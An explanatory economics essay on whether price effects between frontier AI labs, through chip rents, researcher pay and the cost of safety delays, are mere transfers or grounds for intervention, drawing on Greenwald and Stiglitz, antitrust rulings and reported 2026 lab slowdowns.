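# Pecuniary externalities among AI labs and the case for intervention

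## What a pecuniary externality is and how AI labs affect one another

A pecuniary externality is an effect that one party's action has on others only by changing market prices. Economists have argued about these effects since the early 1930s, and the standard view is that they don't harm the economy as a whole, however much they hurt particular people. Frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable AI models, affect one another this way because they rent the same chips and hire from the same small pool of researchers. One lab's launch can also make it harder for the next lab to be careful, but it is less clear whether that effect is a pecuniary externality.

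In early 2026, for example, demand soared for Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 and its programming tool Claude Code. The lab's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $25 billion about a quarter later. Every customer request runs on chips, so Anthropic needed more of them. Over roughly the same months, the rent for an H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, rose by almost 40 per cent on one-year contracts, from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. These figures come from *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) by SemiAnalysis, a firm that sells price data and arranges some rentals itself. The report also lists other causes: freely downloadable models, new money raised by several labs, a boom in AI-made images and video, and costly memory that led some operators to put off new data centres. Claude's growth explains part of the rise, but nobody has measured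 how much.

The same success affected Anthropic's rivals differently. In March 2026 Fidji Simo, who runs OpenAI's applications business, told staff that Anthropic's gains should be a "wake-up call", and Quartz reported that her colleagues were identifying lower-priority work. She said the company was acting "as if it's a code red", according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Shelving Side Projects to Focus on Key Business*. OpenAI changed its focus, but there was no sign of an earlier release.

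An episode from the previous winter comes closer to a rushed launch. After Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red" and postponed other projects to put staff and computing power into ChatGPT. The Verge reported that OpenAI had moved the release of its next model, GPT-5.2, from later in December to the 9th, according to Sun (2025). It came out on the 11th. *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind* (Kahn, 2025) reports Simo's denial that the code red had set the date. OpenAI executives also said that outside customers had been testing the model for several weeks. If so, the model was finished before the code red, but OpenAI could still have moved up its release, so The Verge's report may still be right. Kahn does not mention OpenAI skipping any safety test. OpenAI has also put pressure on Google, which declared its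 own "Code Red" over ChatGPT three years earlier (Goldman, 2025).

### Two kinds of externality

An externality is a harm or benefit that an action brings to someone other than the people who chose it. For example, a neighbour who drums at midnight keeps the whole street awake. Economists classify externalities by how they affect others. A technological externality affects other people's welfare or output directly rather than through prices, as when smoke from a workshop dirties the sheets at the laundry next door. A pecuniary externality affects people only through prices, as when city families buying second homes in a village push up house prices, and a young couple who grew up there can no longer afford to stay.

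"Technological" here refers to how much a firm must put in to get a unit of output, not to computers. The smoke counts as technological because the laundry now has to wash every sheet twice.

Greenwald and Stiglitz (1986) formalize the difference in *Externalities in Economies with Imperfect Information and Incomplete Markets*. They write a household's wellbeing as a function *u*(*x*, *z*), where *x* is the bundle of goods it consumes and *z* is everything else that affects it but that it takes as given, such as the level of pollution. Prices do not appear in this function, but they limit which bundles the household can afford. A firm's maximum profit likewise depends on the prices it faces and on its own *z*. An action's effect on others is pecuniary if it changes only the prices they face, and technological if it changes their *z* directly. The effect on the village couple is pecuniary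 because their budget is tighter but their *z* is unchanged. The effect on the laundry is technological because its *z* is worse, even though it faces the same prices.

The distinction began as a point about costs in "Cost Curves and Supply Curves", which the economist Jacob Viner presented to an economists' society in Vienna in September 1930 and published the following year (Gehrke 2019, *Three outstanding NOeG presentations*). De V. Graaff (2018), in *Pecuniary and Non-pecuniary Economies*, thinks the term "pecuniary economies" is probably Viner's. Viner wanted to know why an industry's costs per unit might rise as the industry grows. The pecuniary reason was that a growing industry buys more labour and materials and so drives up their prices. The other reason was technological, but he had trouble finding a convincing example. The best he could offer was an industry whose own lorries clog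 the roads they travel on. He therefore considered the pecuniary kind to be the one of practical importance.

Welfare economists later reversed that ranking. In *On the definition of externality as a missing market*, Berta (2017) describes how Tibor Scitovsky, in 1954, separated two meanings of an external effect that economists had conflated. In the theory of competitive markets, Scitovsky wrote, the term meant a direct, unpriced interaction among producers, among consumers or between the two groups. In writing on the industrialisation of poor countries, it also covered price effects, because an investment's profit there can be a poor guide to its value to the country. By the end of the 1960s, Berta finds, theorists of competitive markets generally agreed on the narrower meaning. They excluded price effects on the ground that sellers gain what buyers lose. Berta traces the word "externality"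 itself to a 1957 paper by Francis Bator.

### The first welfare theorem

To judge whether an effect harms the economy as a whole, economists need a test that does not favor one person's interests over another's. The usual test is based on the Pareto improvement, a change that makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off, as when two children swap sandwiches because each prefers the other's. An outcome is Pareto efficient, or Pareto optimal, when no Pareto improvement is possible.

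The first theorem of welfare economics connects this test to markets. In the version in *GE Analysis* (2025), a set of university course slides, the outcome of a competitive economy is Pareto optimal if markets are complete and households and firms take market prices as given. Both conditions are demanding. Markets are complete only if everything anyone cares about has a price, including goods for delivery next year and payments due only if some misfortune occurs. Taking prices as given means that no buyer or seller is large enough to move a price on its own, or at least that none acts as if it were. The textbook version also assumes that people know what they are buying.

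A technological externality breaks the first condition. Berta explains that Kenneth Arrow defined an externality in 1969 as a missing market. There is no market in which the laundry can pay the workshop to smoke less, so the workshop's owner has no reason to take the dirty sheets into account. The theorem still holds when there is a pecuniary externality, because it assumes that prices move with demand. The outcome may still be unfair. An economy in which one family owns nearly everything can be Pareto efficient, because any change that helped the others would make that family worse off.

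No real economy fully meets the conditions. A friction is any feature that keeps a market from the textbook ideal, such as hidden quality, missing insurance or a limit on borrowing. For example, the buyer of a used car cannot see that the gearbox is about to fail. Frictions make plain Pareto efficiency an unfair standard for markets, since an all-knowing planner could improve on any real car market, but no such planner exists. Economists therefore often use a more modest standard called constrained efficiency, which a market meets if even a planner with the same missing markets and information limits as everyone else could not make a Pareto improvement. A used-car market would be constrained efficient if an official who knew no more about gearboxes than the buyers do could find no tax or rule that helped some people and hurt nobody.

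Greenwald and Stiglitz concluded that economies with imperfect information and missing markets almost never reach even this modest standard, and that price effects are part of the reason. Most of the dispute over AI labs is about whether that conclusion applies to them.

### Three channels between labs

Labs affect one another through the price of compute, through the pay of researchers and through what this report calls the price of caution.

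Compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity that labs need to train and run AI models, is close to the case Viner had in mind, and closer than most industries come. Gehrke describes the economist Piero Sraffa's 1925 objection that an industry's growth raises its own costs without affecting other industries' costs only in the exceptional case where it uses the whole supply of something. Top-end AI chips nearly fit this exception because few buyers outside AI want them. But phones and laptops also need memory, so AI's growth affects prices for buyers who have nothing to do with AI. SemiAnalysis found that contract prices for two common types of memory were heading for roughly fourfold and fivefold year-on-year increases in early 2026, and it saw the surge in demand for AI spreading to fibre-optic cable and gas turbines.

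Rising chip rents burden smaller labs more than the biggest ones. According to SemiAnalysis, the biggest labs sign four- or five-year contracts for very large clusters, so they do not pay higher rents until they need more capacity. Smaller labs and start-ups mostly rent for one to three years, so they face the new price sooner. The large labs also tighten this shorter-term market by renting there to top up their supply and by renewing leases on older chips that would otherwise have become available. The main winners are rental firms that own many H100s and have short contracts to reprice.

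H100 rents were still above their 2025 low in the autumn of 2026. In October, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported $2.74 an hour in an index of actual transactions and a median of $3.53 in advertised offers. Neither figure measures quite what SemiAnalysis measured in the spring, so the three numbers do not form one series.

Researchers' pay works in much the same way. Few people have helped train a frontier model, and it takes years for others to gain that experience. When a lab with new revenue offers experienced researchers more money, its rivals must match the offer or lose them, and so must universities and government institutes that want the same skills. The higher pay is a transfer from employers to researchers. Unlike a chip, though, a researcher who changes employer also brings knowledge, which can affect a rival's output directly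 rather than through prices.

The third channel works through the price of caution. Caution here means testing, safeguards and delay that lower the chance of harm at a cost to the lab, and its price is the revenue, funding or market position the lab gives up for one more unit of it. Suppose, with invented figures, that a lab has a model ready for sale and is considering six more weeks of tests. If no rival offers anything as good, most customers will wait, and the delay costs the lab $50 million. If a rival then launches an equally good model, customers who would have waited leave, and the same delay costs $300 million. The tests need no more staff or chips than before, but the rival's launch has raised the price of a week of caution from about $8 million to $50 million. The price can also fall. After a rival's model causes a public accident, customers may be willing to wait, or even pay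 extra, for a model that has had more testing.

Anthropic made such a decision at the end of November 2026, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company was slowing down to improve security and alignment, the work of making models behave as their makers intend. Press accounts differ on what exactly it delayed. *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) describes a postponement of pretraining, the first stage in building a model, from November to January. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes a pause in the general release of new advanced models. The cost to Anthropic depends on which it delayed, because a late start to training puts off a future product, while a halt to releases may hold back one that customers would pay for today. *Anthropic announces six-week delay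 for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Amodei may also extend the delay if progress by January disappoints him, so Anthropic cannot yet know the full cost. He wants other companies to slow down too. If they did, Anthropic would have fewer customers to lose while it waits, so the delay would cost it less.

The price of caution is a price only by analogy. Economists would call it an opportunity cost, the value of the best thing a lab gives up by being cautious. It affects decisions as a price does, because a lab that cares about money will tend to be less cautious when caution means giving up more. But it doesn't appear on any exchange or in any contract, so each lab has to guess at its own from beliefs about what rivals will release and how patient customers and investors will be. Two labs looking at the same launch may guess very differently. A lab with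 large profits from another business can wait more comfortably than one that must raise money next month.

When the rent of an H100 goes up, the chip's owner collects the increase, but no seller earns more when caution costs a lab more revenue. A rival may pick up the customers who leave, and that part of the effect is ordinary business. But the people who would have been safer with the extra six weeks of testing took no part in any transaction, and the lab's lost revenue does not measure what the tests were worth to them.

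A new bakery that takes half of an old one's customers does real harm to the old bakery's owner, but few people would want a government to forbid it. Many more would want a government to act on smoke from a workshop. The launch of a popular AI model clearly harms rivals who lose customers or pay more for chips, much as the new bakery harms the old one. It may also do harm of the same kind as the smoke. When is a lab's effect on others a reason to intervene rather than just competition?

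## The view that price effects between labs are transfers and need no remedy

The standard view in economics is that a price change alone does not justify intervention, because it moves money between people without reducing the total. McKean (1963), in *Divergences Between Individual and Total Costs Within Government*, reported general agreement among economists that it is "not desirable for people to take pecuniary spillover effects into account" ("spillover" was his word for an externality). His remark applied to private decisions as well as policy. On this view, a lab that rents fewer chips to keep rents down for its rivals is making a mistake.

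Holcombe and Sobel (2001), in *Public Policy Toward Pecuniary Externalities*, argue that markets cannot work efficiently without price effects. They say governments often try to prevent these effects because the political process does not distinguish them from technological externalities such as pollution, and that doing so misallocates resources.

### Netting out and the envelope theorem

The case for this view has two steps. One is netting out, which means that when a price changes, buyers' losses cancel against sellers' gains. If a chip's rent rises by 40 cents an hour, the lab that rents it pays 40 cents more and the owner receives 40 cents more. Greenwald and Stiglitz, who doubt that the view fits real economies, express this step as a formula. Households buy goods and also own the firms that sell them. When a price rises by a small amount *dp*, the net cost to all households together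 is (*x* − *y*)*dp*, where *x* is the quantity they buy and *y* is the quantity their firms sell. Supply equals demand, so *x* − *y* is zero, and so is the net cost.

The other step is the envelope theorem, which implies that when a small price rise leads people to buy less, the cutback itself adds almost no loss. This is because a small change to a choice that was already the best available makes almost no difference to how well off someone is. Suppose *x* chip-hours are worth *V*(*x*) to a lab and the rent is *p* per hour. The lab picks the *x* that maximizes *V*(*x*) − *px*, so the last hour it rents is worth about what it costs. If the rent rises slightly and the lab gives up that hour, it loses the hour's value but saves nearly the same amount in rent. Its loss from the price rise is therefore almost exactly the increase times the number of hours it rents.

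An example with invented figures shows both steps. A chip owner rents out a fixed number of chip-hours at $2.00 each. Lab A launches a popular model and wants a million more hours. No chips are spare, so the rent rises to $2.40. At that price, a rival lab cuts its use from 10 million hours to 9 million, and Lab A rents the hours the rival gives up.

The rival pays 40 cents more on each of the 9 million hours it keeps, or $3.6 million in total. The million hours it gives up were each worth at least $2.00 to it, or it would not have rented them before, and at most $2.40, or it would have kept them. If their values are spread evenly over that range, they average $2.20, which is 20 cents above the old rent, so the rival loses another $0.2 million. The owner receives 40 cents more on all 10 million hours. Lab A, by assumption, values its extra hours at exactly the new price, so it gains nothing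 on them.

| Who | Effect | Gain or loss |
|---|---|---|
| Rival | Higher rent on 9 million hours | −$3.6 million |
| Rival | Lost value of 1 million hours, less the old rent | −$0.2 million |
| Chip owner | Higher rent on 10 million hours | +$4.0 million |
| Lab A | Extra hours worth exactly their rent | $0 |
| Total | | +$0.2 million |

The table leaves out the hours that Lab A was already renting, because the extra rent it pays on them also goes to the owner and cancels out. The total rises by $0.2 million because a million chip-hours moved from uses worth $2.20 on average to uses worth $2.40. The gain is larger if some of Lab A's new hours are worth more than $2.40 to it, as they may well be after a successful launch.

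The envelope theorem is easier to see with a smaller price change. If the rent had risen by only 4 cents and the rival had given up 100,000 hours, the owner would have gained $400,000 and the rival would have lost $398,000. The price change is a tenth of the earlier one, but the $2,000 difference between the gain and the loss is only a hundredth of the earlier $0.2 million. As price changes get smaller, the effect of people's adjustments shrinks much faster than the transfer, so economists ignore that effect for small changes.

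The rival is still $3.8 million worse off, but a government could not reverse the change without hurting someone else more. If it forced the rent back to $2.00 and the chips back to the rival, the rival would gain $3.8 million and the owner would lose $4.0 million. Even if the rival paid its entire gain to the owner, the owner would still be worse off, so the reversal could not be made a Pareto improvement.

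Making Lab A pay for the rival's loss would not work either. Lab A only breaks even on its extra hours, so a bill for $3.8 million would stop it from renting them, and the chips would stay in the less valuable use. The same thing would happen if Lab A's managers, out of sympathy, counted the rival's loss as a cost but ignored the owner's gain. The economy therefore does better when a lab ignores its effect on rents entirely than when it counts only the rival's loss.

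In separate 2022 papers, the philosophers Richard Endörfer and Hayden Wilkinson argued that price effects are in some sense morally problematic, even if they do not always call for regulation. *The Moral Status of Pecuniary Externalities*, a reply in the *Journal of Business Ethics*, rejects both arguments and concludes that such effects "should be left alone". Economists who worry about the losers can also favour helping them through ordinary taxes and benefits, which can support people in need whatever caused their loss. A frontier lab with a higher chip bill would be a low priority for such help.

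### Prices as signals for investment

The example holds the number of chips fixed, but high rents also give companies a reason to build more. Suppose a new data centre could supply chip-hours for $2.20 each, including a normal return for its investors. At a rent of $2.00, nobody would build it. At $2.40, it would earn an extra 20 cents per chip-hour, and builders would keep adding capacity until the rent fell to about $2.20. That would reverse half of the rival's rent increase. If a government had instead held the rent at $2.00, the rival would have avoided the increase, but Lab A would have been left waiting for chips because nobody would have had a reason to add capacity.

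High rents also affect how labs use the chips they already have. The rival in the example gave up its least valuable hours first, and it now has more reason to write software that needs fewer chips. Higher pay for researchers can likewise lead some physicists and programmers to train for AI instead of going into other fields, although this takes years.

Electricity is an input to compute, and its price provides some evidence of how large these effects are. *Processing Power* (Kay, Reaser and Taylor, 2026) modelled which American power plants run in each hour and estimated that existing data centres had raised wholesale electricity prices by 2 to 6 per cent on average, and by much more near big clusters. *The Energy Cost of AI and Data Centers* (Darmouni, Lehner and Zhang, 2026) found that investment in local power supply can offset the effects on other users, but at a large capital cost.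 HEC Paris' *AI Data Centers Amplify Grid and Energy Price Risks* (2026) puts the investment needed to meet all projected demand at $300 billion to $800 billion.

HEC Paris estimates that even without new power plants, losses outside the data-centre sector would stay below 0.1 per cent of GDP. Two-thirds of them would fall on Texas, Virginia and the Carolinas, where wholesale prices could rise by 20 to 40 per cent. This pattern is roughly what netting out predicts, because much of what users pay in higher bills is income for the owners of power plants. But these are projections of what investment could do, and they do not show that investors will build enough in time. Darmouni and colleagues also concluded that the main economic cost of AI's electricity demand was a less reliable grid and more exposure to volatile fuel prices, rather than the average price effect. Electricity lost in a blackout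 is not a transfer, because nobody else receives it.

Some studies suggest that data centres can lower households' bills by spreading the fixed costs of the grid over more customers. Lee and Schmalz argue in *Data Centers and Electricity Bills* (2026) that the data mostly contradict this. The case for leaving prices alone does not depend on bills falling, since higher bills would still be a transfer from households to power companies.

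### Losses to competitors

Labs also lose money when a rival's model improves. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) calls this loss a "negative pecuniary externality" and expresses it as ∂*q*ᵢ/∂*K*ⱼ < 0, where *K*ⱼ is a competitor's AI capital, such as its models, and *q*ᵢ is the value to a lab of one more unit of its own. In the paper's model, a lab's market share depends on its capability relative to the whole industry, so when a competitor becomes more capable, the lab's share falls and its investment is worth less. But the shares must add up to 100 per cent, so other labs gain whatever share this lab loses. Customers gain too, because they can use a better model.

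If labs could claim compensation for such losses, any lab that made an improvement would owe money to every other lab. *A Tale of Two Externalities*, an essay on Libertarianism.org, makes this point about business in general: a firm with a property right to its future profits could keep newcomers out, and customers would be worse off. Its example is Chicago's taxi companies, which sued the city for letting Uber operate without the licences they had to hold, arguing that the city had in effect taken their property. Judge Richard Posner rejected the claim because the companies had no right to future profits or to the value of their licences.

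American competition law treats such losses similarly. In the 1960s Brunswick, a maker of bowling equipment, began taking over bowling centres that could not pay what they owed it. Three competing centres sued for the profits they would have made if those centres had closed. A jury awarded them about $2.4 million, which the trial court roughly tripled as the law required. The US Supreme Court set the award aside in *Brunswick Corp. v. Pueblo Bowl-O-Mat, Inc.* (1977). Justice Marshall, quoting an earlier case, wrote for the Court that antitrust law is for "the protection of competition, not competitors". Even if the takeovers were illegal, he reasoned, the competing centres had lost money only because competition had continued.

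The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Weyerhaeuser Co. v. Ross-Simmons Hardwood Lumber Co., Inc.* (2007) is closer to the market for chips because it concerned a firm that bid up the price of an input its rivals needed. Weyerhaeuser was buying about 65 per cent of the alder logs sold in the Pacific Northwest. Logs made up as much as 75 per cent of a sawmill's costs, and between 1998 and 2001 their price rose while the price of finished lumber fell. Ross-Simmons, a competing mill, closed in 2001 and blamed Weyerhaeuser's bidding. It won about $79 million in the lower courts, but the Supreme Court unanimously overturned the judgment. The Court noted that a firm may bid high because demand for its products has grown, because it is more efficient or because it fears a shortage. Any of these could be true of a lab after a successful launch. The Court wrote that such bidding is "essential to competition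 and innovation" and added that higher input prices encourage new sellers to enter the market.

High bidding can still be illegal, but the Court's test is demanding. The bidding must push the cost of the firm's products above their selling price, and there must be a dangerous probability that the firm will later recover its losses by using its power as a dominant buyer to force input prices down. A lab that sells its services at a loss to grow might meet the first condition without planning to ruin its rivals. The second would be much harder to meet, because the lab could not easily force chip rents down later if several other large companies still wanted chips.

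The Court was partly concerned that judges cannot reliably tell harmful bidding from useful bidding, and that mistaken verdicts would discourage useful bidding. A rule designed around that concern will let some harmful bidding through, so the decision does not prove that all lawful bidding is harmless.

The law is stricter when rivals agree to compete less. In the chip example, Lab A and its rival could agree not to bid against each other, which would keep the rent at $2.00. The rival would avoid its $3.8 million loss and Lab A would lose nothing. The owner would miss out on $4.0 million. The agreement would remove the pecuniary externality but leave the economy $0.2 million poorer.

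A September 2026 lawsuit applies the same law to the speed of AI development. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* reports that AI users in Florida and California accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX of illegally restraining competition by publicly agreeing to slow down together. The users say the slowdown makes their subscriptions less valuable, but they do not object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). AI companies have also asked Congress and federal regulators for an exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. The Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", or building protection against new competitors, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

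### What the view assumes

The argument that price effects need no remedy works only if buyers and sellers take prices as given, markets are complete and nothing else distorts prices. Its defenders can accept this limit because the conditions are close to those of the first welfare theorem.

The chip example strains the assumption that labs take prices as given, because Lab A's launch raises the rent by a fifth. A lab that knows it has this effect may rent fewer chips than would be efficient, in order to keep its own rent down. This is the opposite of the problem its rivals complain about. A dominant chip seller could also keep supply short, and then high prices would bring in less new capacity than they should.

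Lee and Schmalz show why complete markets matter. In the simplest version of their model, data centres raise the demand for a fixed supply of electricity. Households borrow to pay their higher bills and later receive the power companies' extra revenue, so their total welfare stays the same. If households have already borrowed as much as they can, they must cut their other spending instead, and the gains and losses no longer cancel. In the model, the people who pay the bills also receive the revenue, which favours the view that price effects need no remedy. A tenant in Virginia may own no shares in a power company. She would have good reason to mind her loss even with working markets, though it would then be a question of fairness rather than efficiency.

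Gains and losses also cancel only if profits stay within the economy, as Greenwald and Stiglitz note. If a British lab pays more to an American chip owner, the gain and loss cancel for the world but not for Britain. A government that cares only about its own residents could therefore object to a price rise that is harmless overall.

The assumption that nothing else distorts prices matters most for AI. In the example, the chips moved to a "more valuable use" only in the sense that Lab A would pay more for them. Suppose each hour Lab A runs does 30 cents more harm to outsiders than an hour at the rival, and nobody charges Lab A for it. The move then causes $0.3 million of extra harm, which turns the $0.2 million gain into a $0.1 million loss. Greenwald and Stiglitz accept that price effects are harmless when prices reflect true costs, but doubt that they fully do so in any real economy.

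## The view that price effects justify intervention when markets are imperfect

Greenwald and Stiglitz agree with the standard view that when a price rises, sellers gain what buyers lose. But they argue that in most real markets, a change in prices also changes something that has no price of its own, such as the average quality of the goods on sale or the care that insured people take. The effects of those changes do not cancel out, so a government that knows no more than the traders do could almost always find a small tax or subsidy that makes some people better off and nobody worse off.

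Greenwald and Stiglitz were arguing against a belief long common among economists, that a market with poor information does as well as anyone could once one counts the cost of gathering information. They replied that economists had suggested this without proving it. They agreed that the cost of gathering information is as real as the cost of making goods, so they decided not to call such economies "imperfect" in their title.

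### The test

The 1986 model has households, firms and a government. Households buy goods at prices *q* and own the firms, which sell at prices *p*. The variables in *z* include both pollution and things the market determines, such as average quality, the time it takes to find a job or the pattern of next year's prices. At the start there is no tax, so *q* and *p* are equal.

The government then puts a small tax *t* on one good, which opens a gap between *q* and *p*. It also gives each household, or takes from it, whatever amount keeps it exactly as well off as before. The money left over is the government's net revenue, *R*. If *R* is positive, the government could distribute it and make people better off without hurting anyone, so the original economy was not constrained efficient. If a small tax makes *R* negative, a small subsidy makes it positive. The original economy can therefore be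 constrained efficient only if d*R*/d*t*, the change in net revenue per unit of tax, is zero.

Most of the effects of the tax cancel. Let *x* be the quantity that households buy and *y* the quantity that firms sell. Per unit of tax, buyers pay an extra *x*(1 + d*p*/d*t*), because the price they face rises by the tax plus any change in the seller's price. Firms receive an extra *y* d*p*/d*t*, which goes to the households that own them, and the government collects *x*. Since *x* equals *y*, these amounts add up to zero. The envelope theorem takes care of the changes in what people buy and make, just as it does in the standard view. Only the effect of the tax on *z* remains:

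d*R*/d*t* = Π − *B*

Π is the sum over all firms of the change in profit per unit of *z*, times the change in *z* per unit of tax. *B* is the same sum for households, with profit replaced by the least they must spend to stay as well off as before. For example, if the tax raises average quality, firms that buy the good earn more, so Π is positive. Households can spend less and stay as well off, so *B* is negative, and the government has revenue left over.

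A price change that does not affect *z* adds nothing to this formula, which is the standard result. But prices often do affect *z*. A higher wage can change which workers apply for jobs, and a higher price for used cars can change which owners decide to sell. The economy then passes the test only if the change in *z* affects nobody's profit or welfare, or if Π and *B* happen to be equal, which Greenwald and Stiglitz consider unlikely.

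The result supports small interventions better than large ones. With a larger tax, the formula gains another term, *t* d*x*/d*t*, which is normally negative because the tax deters purchases worth more than they cost to supply. At the best tax, a further increase would add as much to this loss as it gains through *z*. Failing the test shows that an economy is inefficient, but an economy that passes might still benefit from some other measure, such as a quota.

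### Hidden quality

One case in the paper is a labour market in which employers hire from a common pool without knowing how good each worker is. Suppose, with invented figures, that several AI companies hire 1,000 people a day through an agency to check their models' answers. Half of the checkers are careful and do work worth $300 a day, while the rest are careless and do work worth $100. The companies cannot tell them apart, so everyone earns the average, $200. A careful checker who could earn $250 elsewhere stays away, although her work here would be worth $300.

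Now suppose the government pays everyone who works through the agency a subsidy of $1 a day, and the wage stays at $200. The careless checkers work there regardless of the pay, but the extra dollar attracts ten more careful ones, who could have earned between $200 and $201 elsewhere.

| Who | Effect of the $1 subsidy | Gain or loss per day |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies | Ten more checkers produce $300 each and cost $200 each | +$1,000 |
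| Existing checkers | $1 more for each of 1,000 people | +$1,000 |
| New checkers | $201 instead of about $200.50 elsewhere | +$5 |
| Government | $1 for each of 1,010 people | −$1,010 |
| Total | | +$995 |

The government could take back what the companies and the checkers gained, leave them all where they started and still have $995. In the formula, *z* is the average value of a checker's work, which rises by about $1. That increase is worth about $1,000 in profit to companies employing 1,000 checkers, so Π is about $1,000 per dollar of subsidy. *B* is zero because households do not hire checkers. The $5 difference between $1,000 and $995 is the loss from drawing people out of other jobs, which matters more as the subsidy grows. At a subsidy of $100 a day, the next careful recruit would give up a job worth $300, and a larger subsidy would do harm.

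The government in this example needs to know only whether average quality rises, which it could learn by testing a random sample of checkers. It does not need to know which checkers are careful. Greenwald and Stiglitz find that in this setting any small tax or subsidy that raises average quality is beneficial. Nobody has to calculate separately what the better quality costs sellers, because sellers already weighed that cost when they decided whether to offer it.

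Whether a subsidy or a tax is the right policy still depends on which workers respond to higher pay. If it attracted mainly careless checkers, a subsidy would lower the average quality of the pool, and a small tax would help instead. The argument also assumes that employers can't select better workers from the pool. Greenwald and Stiglitz concede that buyers can sometimes learn about the specific item they are buying. A lab that interviews a researcher for two days and reads her code can do this, unlike a company that takes whoever the agency sends.

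Similarly, a fire insurer cannot watch how careful each customer is with candles, so it bases the premium on how careful customers are on average, and no customer has a reason to consider her own small effect on the premium. Greenwald and Stiglitz conclude that governments should subsidise goods that prevent insured losses, such as fire extinguishers, and tax goods that cause them, such as alcohol. The benefit of a small tax like this equals the fall in insurance payouts. But if insurers could base each customer's premium on everything she buys that affects how careful she is, these taxes would have no further benefit.

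### Missing insurance

A price change can also do more than transfer money when people cannot insure against the future. Greenwald and Stiglitz model a two-period economy in which people can save in only one form and cannot buy a policy that pays out only if, say, rents go up. The variables in *z* are now next year's prices in each possible situation. Everyone takes these prices as given, although everyone's decisions this year help determine them.

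Suppose that demand for AI will either boom or slump next year, with equal chances, and that a small lab will rent a million chip-hours from a chip owner in either case. The lab will be short of cash in a boom and have few uses for it in a slump, so it values an extra dollar at $1.50 of today's money in a boom and 50 cents in a slump. A dollar saved today will be available in either case and is therefore worth $1 on average, so the lab would not benefit from saving more. The chip owner values an extra dollar at $1 in both cases.

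A small subsidy for new data centres this year would lower next year's rent by 10 cents if there is a boom. In a slump, some chips would stand idle anyway, and the rent would not change. In a boom, the lab would save $100,000 and the owner would lose the same amount. But the lab values that $100,000 at $150,000, so a one-in-two chance of saving it is worth $75,000 to the lab today. The owner's expected loss is $50,000. If the lab paid the owner $60,000 today, both would be better off.

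With complete markets, this opportunity would not exist. The lab would buy insurance that paid out only in a boom, perhaps from the chip owner, until the lab and the chip owner valued an extra dollar in a boom equally. A lower rent would then only transfer money from the chip owner to the lab.

The gain also disappears in some economies without insurance. If the lab and the owner were both risk-neutral, caring only about the average amount of money they would have, a dollar would be worth the same to them in a boom as in a slump. If all traders were identical, they would have no reason to trade, so a change in the rent would transfer no money between them. If there were only one good, there would be no relative price to change. Greenwald and Stiglitz regard these conditions as very special. These exceptions apply only to missing insurance, however. In their example of fire insurance, all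 households are identical and the market is still inefficient.

The conclusion could be reversed for a different lab. Suppose its revenue rises sharply in a boom and falls sharply in a slump, so that it values a boom dollar at 50 cents and a slump dollar at $1.50. The fall in the boom rent is then worth $25,000 to the lab but still costs the owner $50,000. A subsidy for data centres would do harm, and a small tax on them would help.

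Lee and Zeckhauser had already found in *Pecuniary Externalities Do Matter when Contingent Claims Markets are Incomplete* (1982) that the error can be in either direction. In their examples, one group of people makes good X and another makes good Y. Two situations are equally likely, and each producer must decide how much effort to devote to each situation before knowing which will occur. They trade once they know.

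In one example, makers of X are twice as productive in the first situation as in the second, while makers of Y are twice as productive in the second as in the first. With no insurance for sale, producers hedge by putting effort into the situation where they are less productive. Each makes 1.115 units in its good situation and 0.4425 in its bad one. If they all hedged less and made 1.2035 and 0.3983 units instead, everyone's expected wellbeing would rise from 1.2091 to 1.2106 on Lee and Zeckhauser's scale.

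When all the makers of X produce less in their bad situation, X becomes scarcer and its price rises just when they are poor. The price falls in their good situation, when they can afford it. These price changes work as insurance, but no single producer can move the price, so each hedges too much. The gain is small, equivalent to about 0.25% more of both goods.

In the other example, the makers of X are equally productive in both situations, while the makers of Y are eight times as productive in the first as in the second. Both goods are scarce in the second situation, and everyone would gain if the makers of X put more effort into that situation. The market outcome is therefore too risky. Lee and Zeckhauser note that price changes offer no such gain if everyone faces the same opportunities, an exception they call "all in the same boat." Labs that suffer from the same chip shortage partly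 fit this exception, but the owners of the chips face different opportunities from the labs.

John Geanakoplos and Heraklis Polemarchakis proved a general theorem of this kind in 1986. Magill and Shafer (1991) restate it in *Incomplete Markets* for an economy with several goods, several possible futures and fewer kinds of financial asset than futures. The planner in the theorem can change only how much of each existing asset people hold at the start and what they pay for it. Prices then adjust, and the planner cannot create new insurance or interfere with later trade. In almost every such economy, the planner can still make everyone better off. There are exceptions, but a tiny change in people's tastes or possessions is enough to remove them.

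The theorem also requires the number of people to be smaller than the number of futures times one less than the number of goods. With three futures and ten goods, it covers at most 26 people. The limit exists because the planner helps people by shifting relative prices, and it needs enough relative prices to make everyone better off. Magill and Shafer cite an example by Andreu Mas-Colell in which the theorem fails without the limit. If the planner can also transfer money between people, it can improve the welfare of any number of them. The theorem has exceptions like those of Greenwald and Stiglitz. Another exception is an economy with no financial assets, which is constrained efficient because the planner has nothing to rearrange.

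### Why the effect does not vanish in a large economy

Greenwald and Stiglitz prove that one firm's order can matter to others even in a market with thousands of traders, where it barely moves the price. Suppose that 100 firms each rent a million chip-hours and that one more order raises the rent by a cent per chip-hour. Together the firms pay an extra $1 million. If there were 1,000 such firms and ten times as many chips, the same order would raise the rent by only a tenth of a cent, but ten times as many firms would pay it, so the total would still be $1 million.

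With complete markets, the chip owners' gain cancels the renters' $1 million loss in both cases. If a dollar is worth 25 cents more to the renters than to the owners, the order destroys $250,000 of value in both cases. A small lab therefore cannot argue that its own effect on rents is negligible compared with the size of its order. The loss also does not depend on any firm having market power.

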